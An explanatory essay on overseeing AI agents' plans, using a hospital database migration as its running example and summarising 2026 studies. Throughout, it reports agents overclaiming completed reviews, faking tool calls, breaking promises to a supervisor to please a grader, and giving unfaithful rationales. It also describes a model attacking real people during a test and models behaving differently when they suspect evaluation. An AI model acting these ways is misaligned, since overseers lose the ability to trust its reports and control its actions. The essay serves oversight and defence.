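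In the hospital case, five critics from five companies could all read the agent's folder and wrongly agree that nothing else writes to the old database, because the laboratory's document isn't in the folder. One critic with access to the database's list of accounts could find the laboratory's system.

### Objections that people can use

A correct objection helps only if someone acts on it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 for running the model on each question. The agents sent drafts to outside AI review tools and to a second agent, which acted as a referee and saw only the finished paper. The people who had written the original papers then judged the results.

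The referee agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The human experts also rejected both papers, so the referee was right about the final versions. But the experiment included no good paper, so nobody can tell whether the referee recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

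The AI reviewers had raised many of the problems that the experts later considered most serious, but listed them among numerous minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important. The agents also tended to respond to fundamental criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, while keeping the same data and methods. An agent that treated the hospital's plan this way would keep step 5 and add a note that deletion carries some risk.

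Other AI reviewers have the same trouble with priorities. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed authors and committee members at the AI conference AAAI-26, which tried adding AI reviews to its human ones. They judged the AI reviews more likely than the human ones to overemphasise minor issues, and 49.4% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Litvak's best reviewer made 512 comments on ten papers to catch its 71 planted errors. That is about 50 comments per paper, and few people would work through that many on a five-step plan. Some of the other comments may have been right, since the papers had flaws of their own, but nobody checked.

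Kim and colleagues allowed their AI reviewers at most five criticisms per paper. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The AI reviewers were wrong more often than those human reviewers, but their correct points were more often important and well supported. The limit may not explain the high score, but it is easy to copy.

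The hospital could ask for at most five objections, with the most damaging first. Each would include the step, what would go wrong, and an observation that would settle the matter. For example, an objection might read, "In step 2, another system may change records after the copy. A list of every account that can write to the old database would settle this." A reviewer could ask a database administrator for that list and know the answer in minutes.

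If the reviewing models raise no objections, that proves little when the plan's author might be dishonest. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that auditors often miss deliberately planted flaws.

### Having two models argue

In a method called debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. One could argue for deleting the hospital's old database on Sunday and the other for keeping it for a month. Each has a reason to expose the weak points in the other's case, so the judge doesn't have to find them.

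*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. In its experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development that few people know well. About half began with a mistaken belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words.

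Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. Others talked to a single AI adviser, which the researchers had told to defend either the true or the false statement, and their accuracy did not really change (51.3% to 48.8%). So the benefit came from hearing both sides, and a plan analysis that argues only for the plan is more like the single adviser.

An accuracy of 57.6% is still a poor basis for deleting a database, since guessing would have given 50%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy.

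Reviewers of plans also know which answer the model prefers, a disadvantage these participants didn't have. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that GPT-4 was right most of the time and let them discuss hard questions with it. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't help overall, but it improved accuracy on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

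A model could also judge the debate, but results with model judges have been mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), models imitating particular kinds of people judged claims about COVID-19 correctly 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

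They also tried panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. When the copies had to agree on an answer, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Even when they were free to disagree, the only copy with the right answer abandoned it more often than the only copy with a wrong answer corrected it. A reviewer who consults several critics should therefore collect their objections separately instead of asking for a joint report.

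Debate also needs a question. The hospital could require a debate about every irreversible step, which would cover step 5 even if nobody had noticed anything wrong with it. But nobody would think to arrange a debate about the laboratory, because the plan doesn't mention it.

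## Allow for plans shaped to win approval

Programs, people and second models all let some flawed plans through when reviewing them. The share of flawed plans among those a hospital carries out therefore depends partly on how many flawed plans its reviewers receive, which depends on the model that wrote them. Drexler's reviewers can ignore how the planner works, but they need a rough idea of how often it writes bad plans and whether its training has made the bad ones harder to spot.

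### One reviewer, different planners

Suppose a model submits 1,000 plans, of which 50 are flawed. A reviewer who misses 40% of flawed plans and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones will accept 20 of the 50 flawed plans and 855 of the 950 sound ones. So 20 of the 875 accepted plans, or 2.3%, are flawed.

In general, let p be the share of submitted plans that are flawed, m the miss rate and f the false rejection rate. The chance that a plan is flawed and the reviewer accepts it is pm. The chance that it is sound and the reviewer accepts it is (1 − p)(1 − f). The share of flawed plans among the accepted ones is therefore

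pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

With f fixed at 10%, this gives:

| Flawed plans submitted (p) | Miss rate (m) | Flawed plans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 40% | 16% |
| 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 30% | 90% | 30% |

In the second row, the reviewer works as well as in the first, but the share of accepted plans that are flawed is seven times as high. In the third, the reviewer rejects 100 of the 1,000 plans and probably looks strict, but 95 of those rejections are mistakes, and rejecting every tenth plan unread would have worked just as well.

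Review multiplies the odds that a plan is flawed by m/(1 − f). This factor is 0.44 in the first two rows and 1 in the last two. If flawed plans look better than sound ones, the factor rises above 1, and the accepted plans are worse on average than the submitted ones.

A model that produces fewer flawed plans doesn't necessarily lower the share of flawed plans among those accepted. Suppose a new version cuts the share of flawed plans from 10% to 5%, but the remaining flaws are subtler, so reviewers miss 90% of them instead of 40%. The share among accepted plans rises from 4.7% to 5%, though anyone who looked only at the submitted plans would think the hospital had become safer.

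### The best-looking plan out of a hundred

Selection can raise the miss rate even if no planner is trying to please anyone. Suppose the quality of 100 plans follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A reviewer who could see quality directly would pick the best plan, which would have an expected quality of about 2.5.

The reviewer actually sees a score, which is quality plus an independent error. If the error is also standard normal, the highest of the 100 scores averages about 2.5 × √2 ≈ 3.5. On average, half of any score is quality and half is error, so the winning plan has an expected quality of about 1.8. For an error with standard deviation σ, the expected quality is

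2.5 / √(1 + σ²).

If σ is 3, that comes to about 0.8. The winning score averages about 7.9, so roughly 7.1 of it is error.

Choosing the highest-scoring plan still helps, since a plan picked at random would have an expected quality of 0. Suppose a plan is flawed if its quality is below 0, and the reviewer accepts any plan that scores above 0. With σ at 3, a reviewer who looks at single plans picked at random misses about 40% of the flawed ones. But the highest-scoring plan of 100 will almost always score above 0, so the reviewer will miss close to 100% of the flawed plans chosen this way.

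About 20% of the winners are flawed, and the reviewer who chose them can't reduce that share by applying the same score again. A second reviewer with the 40% miss rate and 10% false rejection rate used earlier would bring it down to 10%, provided the two reviewers' errors are unrelated. So the person or program that picks a plan should not also approve it. Some agents may pick among drafts before anyone sees them, so a reviewer has reason to ask how the agent chose the draft it presents.

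The calculation also rests on the generous assumption that the error is independent of quality. A hospital plan with no backup is shorter and finishes sooner, and Balepur's users tended to favour shorter plans. If σ is 3, a correlation of −1/3 between quality and error cancels the whole benefit of choosing. If the correlation is more negative than that, the chosen plan is worse on average than one picked at random.

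### Training on approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. This repeats the same selection many thousands of times, but each round also changes the model. One rater's random errors tend to average out over so many rounds, but errors that raters share do not, so a model can learn to produce outputs that raters wrongly approve of.

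The best-known experiment on this is now mainly of historical interest. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models either to answer questions about long stories and argue for their answers, or to write programs. They then trained the models further on automatic substitutes for human approval. Thirty-five hired readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, while ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

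| Task and substitute for approval | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, with a rater model made for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, with a general rater model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns are miss rates. Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The judges took as long over the stories as before and slightly longer over the programs, so they hadn't become lazier. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the answers improved and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

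The experiment had serious faults, though. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The rater model never received the stories. The programming task was less affected, with about a third of its prompts cut off.

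Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general rater model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the rater's scores no longer rose as correctness fell. They did this for only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human judges. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions.

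Wen's figures therefore don't reliably show how much ordinary training misleads people. But they may fairly represent training in which neither the model nor its rater has the facts needed to be right, which is the hospital's situation with the laboratory. A rater who has never seen the other team's document can't reward a plan for taking it into account, only for seeming thorough.

### Siding with the grader

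Developers now also train models heavily on tasks that a program or another model grades. A model might learn from this to do what its users want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what users want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model follows its grader or its users by changing what the model believes each of them prefers. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. For each comparison, they made two copies of a version and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded single quotation marks in code while users preferred double ones.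 In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Neither style is better, so if each copy writes in the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the researchers set those three against one another instead, the results changed much less over training.

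In another test, which matters more than the one involving quotation marks, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

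The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so a reviewer who saw it only in that condition would have been impressed by its honesty.

These were unfinished models without safety training, and nobody outside the company could use them. The rise was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two, and the researchers don't know why. They checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it mostly identified the right party. They also examined several other explanations for the rise, such as later versions learning the documents better, but none accounted for it.

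Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor that checks a model's work after release as a grader, and a reviewer at an approval prompt is much like one. A model that aims for approval has reason to get right whatever it expects the reviewer to check, but little reason to be careful with the rest. The flaws in its plans would then tend to be in the parts the reviewer doesn't check. Reviewers could therefore miss a larger share of flawed plans even if the number of flawed plans didn't increase.

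It also means that a miss rate measured with planted flaws can be too low. The person who plants them chooses flaws that seem worth testing, while a plan from such a model contains the flaws that earlier review failed to penalise. If the hospital's reviewers always ask about backups and never about other systems, they should expect plans to cover backups better but still leave out the laboratory.

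The hospital should still give the agent its acceptance criteria, because it wants plans written to meet good criteria. But the hospital can keep a few checks unannounced and change them from one plan to the next.

### Reasons that didn't produce the plan

Training a model on approval can shape the analysis in its plans as well as the steps. Researchers have mostly studied a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, to see whether its stated reasons are faithful.

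*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes a strict standard. A statement in the reasoning is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite doesn't change the model's answer. The conclusion must also depend on the reasoning as a whole. *RFEval* (2026) adds that the reasoning and the answer should form one consistent argument, but treats this as a separate condition, because a model can write a consistent justification for an answer it had already reached.

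In a common test, the researcher asks a multiple-choice question that includes a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model chooses B, the researcher checks whether it mentions the professor. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and others in which models trained to reason acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison that found three such models substantially more faithful than their counterparts without that training, although it tested only one kind of hint.

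*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) comes closest to the plan reviewer's situation because it compares the reasoning that models write for themselves with the answers they show users. Young tested 12 open-weight models and collected 10,506 cases in which a model followed a hint to a wrong answer. In 11.8% of them, the model mentioned the hint in neither its reasoning nor its answer. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the cases.

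Models differed widely. Step-3.5-Flash acknowledged the hint in only its reasoning or only its answer in 94.7% of its cases, compared with 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. When the hint was a professor's opinion, models acknowledged it in both places in 58.8% of cases. When it came from an unethical source, they mostly acknowledged it only in their reasoning. Some of the 10,506 cases may be ordinary mistakes in which the model would have picked the same wrong answer without a hint, so the true rate at which models fail to mention real influences could be somewhat lower.

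A plan analysis is much more like the answer than like the private reasoning. If the software shows the reasoning as well, a reviewer should check it for considerations the analysis leaves out.

An unfaithful rationale can lead the reviewer to address the wrong problem, even if the plan itself is good. Suppose the hospital's request mentioned in passing that the finance department would like to stop paying for the old server. Because of that remark, the model adds step 5, which deletes the old database, but in the analysis it justifies the deletion as a way to stop clinics from booking in that database by mistake. A sensible reviewer replies that the hospital can block the clinics' access instead, and expects the model to drop the deletion. The model may well keep it in the next draft and give a different reason. The rejected alternatives in the analysis are no more informative, since they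 address a concern that wasn't behind the decision.

The reviewer can test this without seeing inside the model by generating ten plans from the original request and ten from the same request without the remark about finance, each in a fresh session. If nine of the first ten plans delete the database and only one of the second ten does, the remark almost certainly matters, because chance would produce a difference that large only about once in a thousand tries. The test works only for influences the reviewer has thought of, but it takes little effort and doesn't rely on the model's explanation of its plan.

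Sometimes the stated reason is a false premise that would permit the action. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, investigated the incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated repeats, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results.

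A reviewer should therefore ask about the premises behind a dangerous step separately, in a new session that doesn't mention the plan. If the model then lists three kinds of system that commonly write to such a database, the plan's omission of other systems looks much worse. Agreement between the two answers proves little, because both could be wrong.

It also helps to compare a model's description of its work with the work itself. When peralice skimmed runs of Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's account was so plausible that the grader seemed to be wrong. On closer inspection, the numbers in the account differed from those in the code.

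### Models that suspect a test

Test tasks can be used to estimate how often a model writes flawed plans, but the estimate is less reliable if the model can distinguish them from real tasks.

AISI tests new models before release. Based on this work, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one of the tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

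That figure counts runs in which the possibility came up, but a model can consider it without acting any differently, so a reviewer needs to know whether the plans change. As cheema points out, under Anthropic's guidelines Claude may notice tests but should behave the same way regardless.

A model's behavior may change in either direction when it thinks it knows what a test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models on long tasks in which an agent has to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its results, but telling it what the test was for raised or lowered them, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap between tests and real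 use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

Peralice, however, found that mentioning a benchmark hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose shortcut rate went from 57% to 53%, although the same mention made the next version, Fable 5.2, take far fewer shortcuts. The results come from one test environment, and peralice calls the work tentative, but they suggest that a single update can change how well a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour elsewhere.

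So the hospital can't take a failure rate from a benchmark and correct it by a standard amount. Its own records of finished jobs are better evidence of how often the agent's plans are flawed, as long as someone checks a month later to see what broke.

Rehearsals are still worth doing. If a trial copy runs at 100,000 records an hour, that speed depends on the two databases and the network, not on whether the model detected that it was a rehearsal. If the agent performs every check on a database called "test", that is much weaker evidence of what it will do on Sunday night, because the name may have revealed the rehearsal.

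### Is handing over a plan already an action?

A long-standing objection to separating the planner from whoever carries out the plan is that a plan affects the world as soon as somebody reads it, because the reader then does something. On this view, a sufficiently capable planner with bad aims can pursue them through its reviewers, so it needs only permission to make proposals.

This doesn't apply equally to every planner. A route planner ranks routes by travel time, without considering how the driver will feel about the list. Searching for the plan that would work best if carried out is different from searching for the plan that would have the best results if read. When a program searches only for the first, nothing in the search favors manipulating anyone.

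But the difference can shrink over time. People discard the plans that strike them as manipulative and adjust the planner to write fewer of them. Some adjustments will remove the manipulation, and others will remove only what people noticed. After enough rounds, people have in effect selected the planner for writing plans that do well with human readers, even though nobody intended this. A language model trained on human approval has already been through much more of this selection than a route planner has when the reviewing starts.

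Rejecting unclear plans limits the damage, because reviewers' scores contain more error when they can't follow a plan. In the earlier calculation, reducing the standard deviation of that error from 3 to 1 raised the expected quality of the chosen plan from 0.8 to 1.8. Reviewers have to judge a plan's clarity by whether they can check its claims, not by how well it is written.

Varying the reviewers also helps, because a plan that fits one reviewer's blind spots may not get past another. Suppose 30% of submitted plans are flawed and two reviewers must both accept a plan. If each misses 40% of flawed plans and rejects 10% of sound ones, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 16% of flawed plans and reject 19% of sound ones. The share of flawed plans among those accepted is then 7.8%, compared with 16% for one reviewer. If both miss the same flaws, the second reviewer adds almost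 nothing. It also helps if the planner can't predict who will read a plan, and if at least one reviewer's verdicts are never used to train it.

None of this would stop a planner that could persuade any reviewer of anything. The hospital's best protection against such a planner is a decision made in advance that can't be reopened on the night. If the hospital has already ruled that nobody may delete the old database for a month, and has withdrawn the agent's permission to do so, even a brilliant argument for step 5 won't let the agent carry it out.

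## Check that the approved plan is what was carried out

Approving the hospital's plan doesn't make the agent follow it. In most coding agents, the approved plan is text that the model reads before it starts work, and the software lets the model skip or add steps. Reviewers can rely on the approval only if software holds the agent to the plan or somebody will notice a departure in time to act on it. If the hospital crosses out step 5 but leaves the agent with permission to delete the old database, the agent can still delete it.

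### How often agents keep to their own plans

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write plans and then act on them. The tasks were simulated household chores (ALFWorld), errands on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified). Each model could see its plan as it worked, but chose each action freely after getting the result of the last one.

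A program then looked for an action that matched each checkable step of the plan, and failed the run if any step was missing or out of order. Extra actions were allowed. For example, one plan was to go to the countertop, take a mug, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent visited two countertops before it found the mug, and the extra visit didn't count as a failure.

| Tasks | Runs that kept the planned order | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of more than 10 steps |
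|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 0–4% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 5–33% |

The ranges cover the three models, and some of the figures for long plans rest on few runs.

The agents may still have done most of what they planned. An agent that independently followed each step 80% of the time would follow all of a six-step plan only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Judging whether a run followed its plan is also hard. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on only 71, and the program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

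The measure ignores extra actions, which is too lenient for a reviewer. An agent that carried out every step of the hospital's plan and also deleted a backup would pass.

Oota and colleagues also tried programs that controlled the execution themselves. With DeepSeek-V4, one of these programs raised success on ALFWorld from 48% to 92%, but it did much more than enforce a plan. It tried three or four plans, each from a fresh start, and a judge model picked the best run. Extra attempts don't explain the whole gain, since the program still beat an agent that had no plan but got three attempts and the same judge. The hospital couldn't make repeated attempts like these, because it can't return to Friday night and start again.

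A simpler program worked through one fixed plan in order, which is closer to carrying out an approved plan. It raised the success rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4, 1 point for Qwen3.6 and 36 points for Gemma-4. Although the program kept the agent to the plan, the agent completed every planned step within its limit on actions in only 54–73% of tasks.

A good plan also did not make success much more likely. Another model scored the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next, and the correlation between score and success never exceeded 0.18. Most plans scored well, though, which limited how strong the correlation could be.

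### Following a plan that someone else wrote

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which agents using four models from 2025 followed a plan written by people to fix software faults. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, fix the code and validate the fix. The researchers also removed the plan, dropped steps, added steps, changed their order, or repeated the plan every five actions.

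Agents fixed fewer faults without the plan, but a plan with an important step missing could be worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced the fault less consistently with a plan that left out only that step than with no plan, so the incomplete plan seems to have made them skip a step they would otherwise have taken. Part of the damage arose instead because DeepSeek-R1 began to produce badly formed commands when its plan changed. Still, an agent that might have backed up the hospital's database unprompted could be less likely to do so if its approved plan doesn't include a backup.

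Repeating the plan every five actions raised the success rate of all four models. This is an easy precaution for a weekend-long job, in which hours of output may bury the original plan.

Some departures from the plan were sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test when a fault was easy to find. In other cases, an agent followed the plan's instruction to write a test, got the test wrong, and kept trying to pass it. The same model fixed the fault when it had no plan. Liu and colleagues therefore advise against training agents to maximise compliance with plans.

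Their compliance score also shows why a reviewer shouldn't rely on an average. It is

(coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3),

where coverage is the share of planned phases that occur, order is the share that occur in the right sequence, and fidelity falls if the agent adds phases of its own. Suppose the hospital's agent does everything except step 3, the only check. Coverage and order are both 4/5 and fidelity is 1, so the score is (0.8 × 0.8 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.86. That looks respectable for a run in which nobody checked the copy.

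### Why removing the plan is a poor test of obedience

Taking away an agent's plan to see what changes can be a misleading test of whether the agent follows it, as Li, Ning and Kong (2026) explain in *The Default Trap*. They gave agents tasks with two useful pieces of information, A and B, that could be looked up in either order. They compared two plans that differed only in whether A or B came first.

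In a set of customer-service tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna looked up A first in 84.9% of runs with no plan, 90.9% with the A-first plan, and 0.3% with the B-first plan. Luna was following the plans closely, but the A-first plan changed little because it matched what Luna would usually have done anyway. Comparing only the A-first runs with the no-plan runs would therefore wrongly suggest that the plan hardly mattered.

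That default was fragile. In a related test, A was the first order on a customer's account and B the last. Without a plan, Luna chose A in 97% of runs, but in none after the researchers reversed the list, though it still followed whichever plan it was given. The hospital should therefore include a check in the plan even if the agent has always done it unprompted.

Following the plan here is consistent with the low figures from Oota and colleagues, because Li and colleagues measured one early choice between two harmless options, while Oota and colleagues required a whole sequence to be carried out. Following the plan's priority didn't clearly help with the whole task. In full customer-service and airline tasks, success rates with a plan differed from those without one by −6.7 to +5.1 percentage points, and every difference could have been due to chance.

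The hospital can use the same method in a rehearsal. It can tell the agent to copy the eye clinic's records before the heart clinic's, then reverse the instruction. If the agent starts with the heart clinic both times, the plan isn't controlling that choice.

### The agent's account of its own work

The agent's summary is the easiest thing to read once the work is done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested how far to trust such summaries in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents built on twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files and say how they had scoped the review. One task was a security audit of a billing service. The files were few enough for every model to read at once, and nobody told the agents to hide anything.

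In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one required file unread, even though a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else. In 53% of the incomplete runs, the agent claimed a full review, and in another 27% it didn't mention the gap. The share with a misleading account ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The false claims hid missed defects. Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but their users knew there was more to check.

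Telling agents to delegate to subagents increased the number of files read, but 83–100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model. When an agent passes on its subagents' claims, the reviewer has one more account to check.

The study used only five tasks, and they were designed to make thorough review laborious, so the rates may be lower for ordinary work. Newer models may also do better. But the hospital's full comparison of 4 million records is the kind of long, dull job an agent might cut short, and "All records verified" would look the same in the summary whether the agent had compared 4 million or 4,000.

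### What an execution record contains

The alternative is a record that software makes as the agent works. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds this record from entries that each have an identifier, the original content and its location in the log. Each command stays with its result, so that a reader who finds "restore the backup" also sees the "permission denied" that followed. Readers must be able to tell a planned action from one the agent carried out, an attempt from a success, and a claim to have checked something from the check itself.

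*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends linking each action to the request behind it, the permissions in force, the data it touched, the time, any validation and any referral to a person. It also advises against using "verified" on its own. The record should name the checker and its evidence, and state how independent the checker was of the agent.

The agent must not be able to edit this record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the research group METR into an incident in which agents expected a grader to inspect their logs. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes logs that accept only additions and link each entry to the one before with a fingerprint, so that later changes are detectable. But a fingerprint can't reveal an action the log never captured. The hospital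 should take its record from the databases, with an administrator in charge of the logs.

Even a complete record needs careful reading. In one demonstration, Sun and colleagues had Codex test a connection to an outside service. All four checks passed and Codex reported success, but the record showed that the software had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. Codex corrected its claim only after the researchers added a review step that made it inspect the evidence. The hospital's comparison could fail in the same way if it read the old records from the copying program's temporary files instead of the old database.

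Models can help search the record, but they miss a lot. Sun and colleagues took 100 real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. They gave eight models the record up to the objection and asked them to find the decision behind it. The models cited a correct entry in 34–55% of sessions, or 37–61% when software first grouped the entries by request, action and response. In a separate test with the grouped record, GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm in 84% of sessions that didn't need one. When the researchers examined three models' failures, they found that the models had been given the relevant entries every time. So a reviewer should use the acceptance criteria to decide on specific questions, then search the record for the answers.

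### Approving the hospital's plan in stages

A single approval on Friday would cover decisions that depend on what happens on Sunday. It would also let early mistakes affect later work, and in the BOBA study agents that got no word on their mistakes completed only 51% of their chains of requests. The hospital can instead approve one stage at a time, and put whatever it can't undo at the end:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the record must contain before the next approval |
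|---|---|---|
| Before the weekend | Run a trial copy and list the accounts that can write to the old database | The measured speed and the list of accounts |
| From Friday 22:00 | Stop bookings, block other writes, back up the old database and copy the records | A successful test of the backup, the number of records copied and any refused writes |
| After the copy | Compare every record | 4 million comparisons against the old database, with no differences |
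| By Monday 06:00 | Switch the clinics | Appointments that receptionists have found in the new database |
| A month later | Nothing, because an administrator deletes the old database | No further approval needed |

Taking the deletion out of the weekend leaves 15 of the 56 hours for the backup and the comparison. The approvals come at the points where the work becomes harder to undo, and there are few enough that people should keep reading them. The switch needs its own approval because bookings made afterwards exist only in the new database.

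The agent's permissions should match the stages of the plan. It can switch the clinics only after somebody has approved the comparison, and it can never delete the old database. These limits enforce the plan at the points where a departure would do the most damage.

### Changes that need fresh approval

No plan can anticipate everything, and an agent that stopped at every surprise would get little done overnight. But Sun and colleagues point out that approving a goal doesn't approve every choice the user never heard about. The hospital can require the agent to stop and ask if it finds that a premise is false, or before it drops or weakens a check, uses access that the plan doesn't list, or makes the work harder to undo. The agent may handle other changes itself, as long as the record includes them.

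| What the agent wants to do | Fresh approval? |
|---|---|
| Copy in smaller batches because the network is slow | No, if the copy will still finish in time |
| Retry a batch that failed | No, because the comparison would catch duplicates |
| Compare a sample because time is short | Yes, because it weakens a check |
| Store an extra backup on another server | Yes, because patients' data would go somewhere the plan doesn't list |
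| Switch one clinic early | Yes, because it happens before the check that should authorise it |

A sensible change can have a harmful side effect. In another of Sun's demonstrations, Codex was comparing two search methods when its usual way of running them in parallel failed. It ran the problems one at a time instead, but the replacement code also changed how each problem got its random numbers, so the comparison with the earlier results was no longer fair. Codex reported the switch but not this consequence. With the added review, it found the problem, restored the original method and ran the experiment again. The agent should therefore say which premises and checks a change affects, even if it thinks there are none.

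Suppose that at 10:00 on Saturday, 12 hours into the copy, the old database's log shows refused writes from a laboratory account that nobody had listed. The block has protected the copy, but the laboratory's changes aren't reaching either database.

An agent might restore the laboratory's access to stop the errors. By then about 1.2 million records are already in the new database, and any that the laboratory changed afterwards would be out of date there. The plan depends on nothing else writing to the old database, so the agent has to ask before restoring access. It can keep copying while it waits, because copying changes nothing in the old database and staff can discard the copy.

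A member of staff rings the laboratory to ask whether its system keeps refused changes and resends them later. If it does, the block can stay, and someone can point the system at the new database before the clinics switch. If it doesn't, the hospital could restore access at 11:00 on Saturday, log every record the laboratory changes, and copy those records again at the end. At 300 changes an hour until Sunday 14:00, that is 8,100 records, which would take about five minutes to copy. The laboratory would also have to re-enter the roughly 3,900 changes that the old database refused between Friday night and 11:00, and hold back new ones during the final comparison.

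Either way, the reviewer approves a new version of the plan, in which the laboratory's system moves to the new database too. If nobody can arrange that by Monday morning, the hospital reopens bookings in the old database and tries again another weekend.

On Monday, the reviewer compares the plan and the record in both directions. Each criterion should have entries showing that it was met, such as 4 million comparisons, and not just a line marked "verified". Each recorded change should match an approved step or be one the agent was allowed to make by itself. If the agent restored the laboratory's access without asking, the reviewer should treat that as a harmful departure from the plan, even if no appointments were lost, and take away the agent's right to change permissions before the next move.
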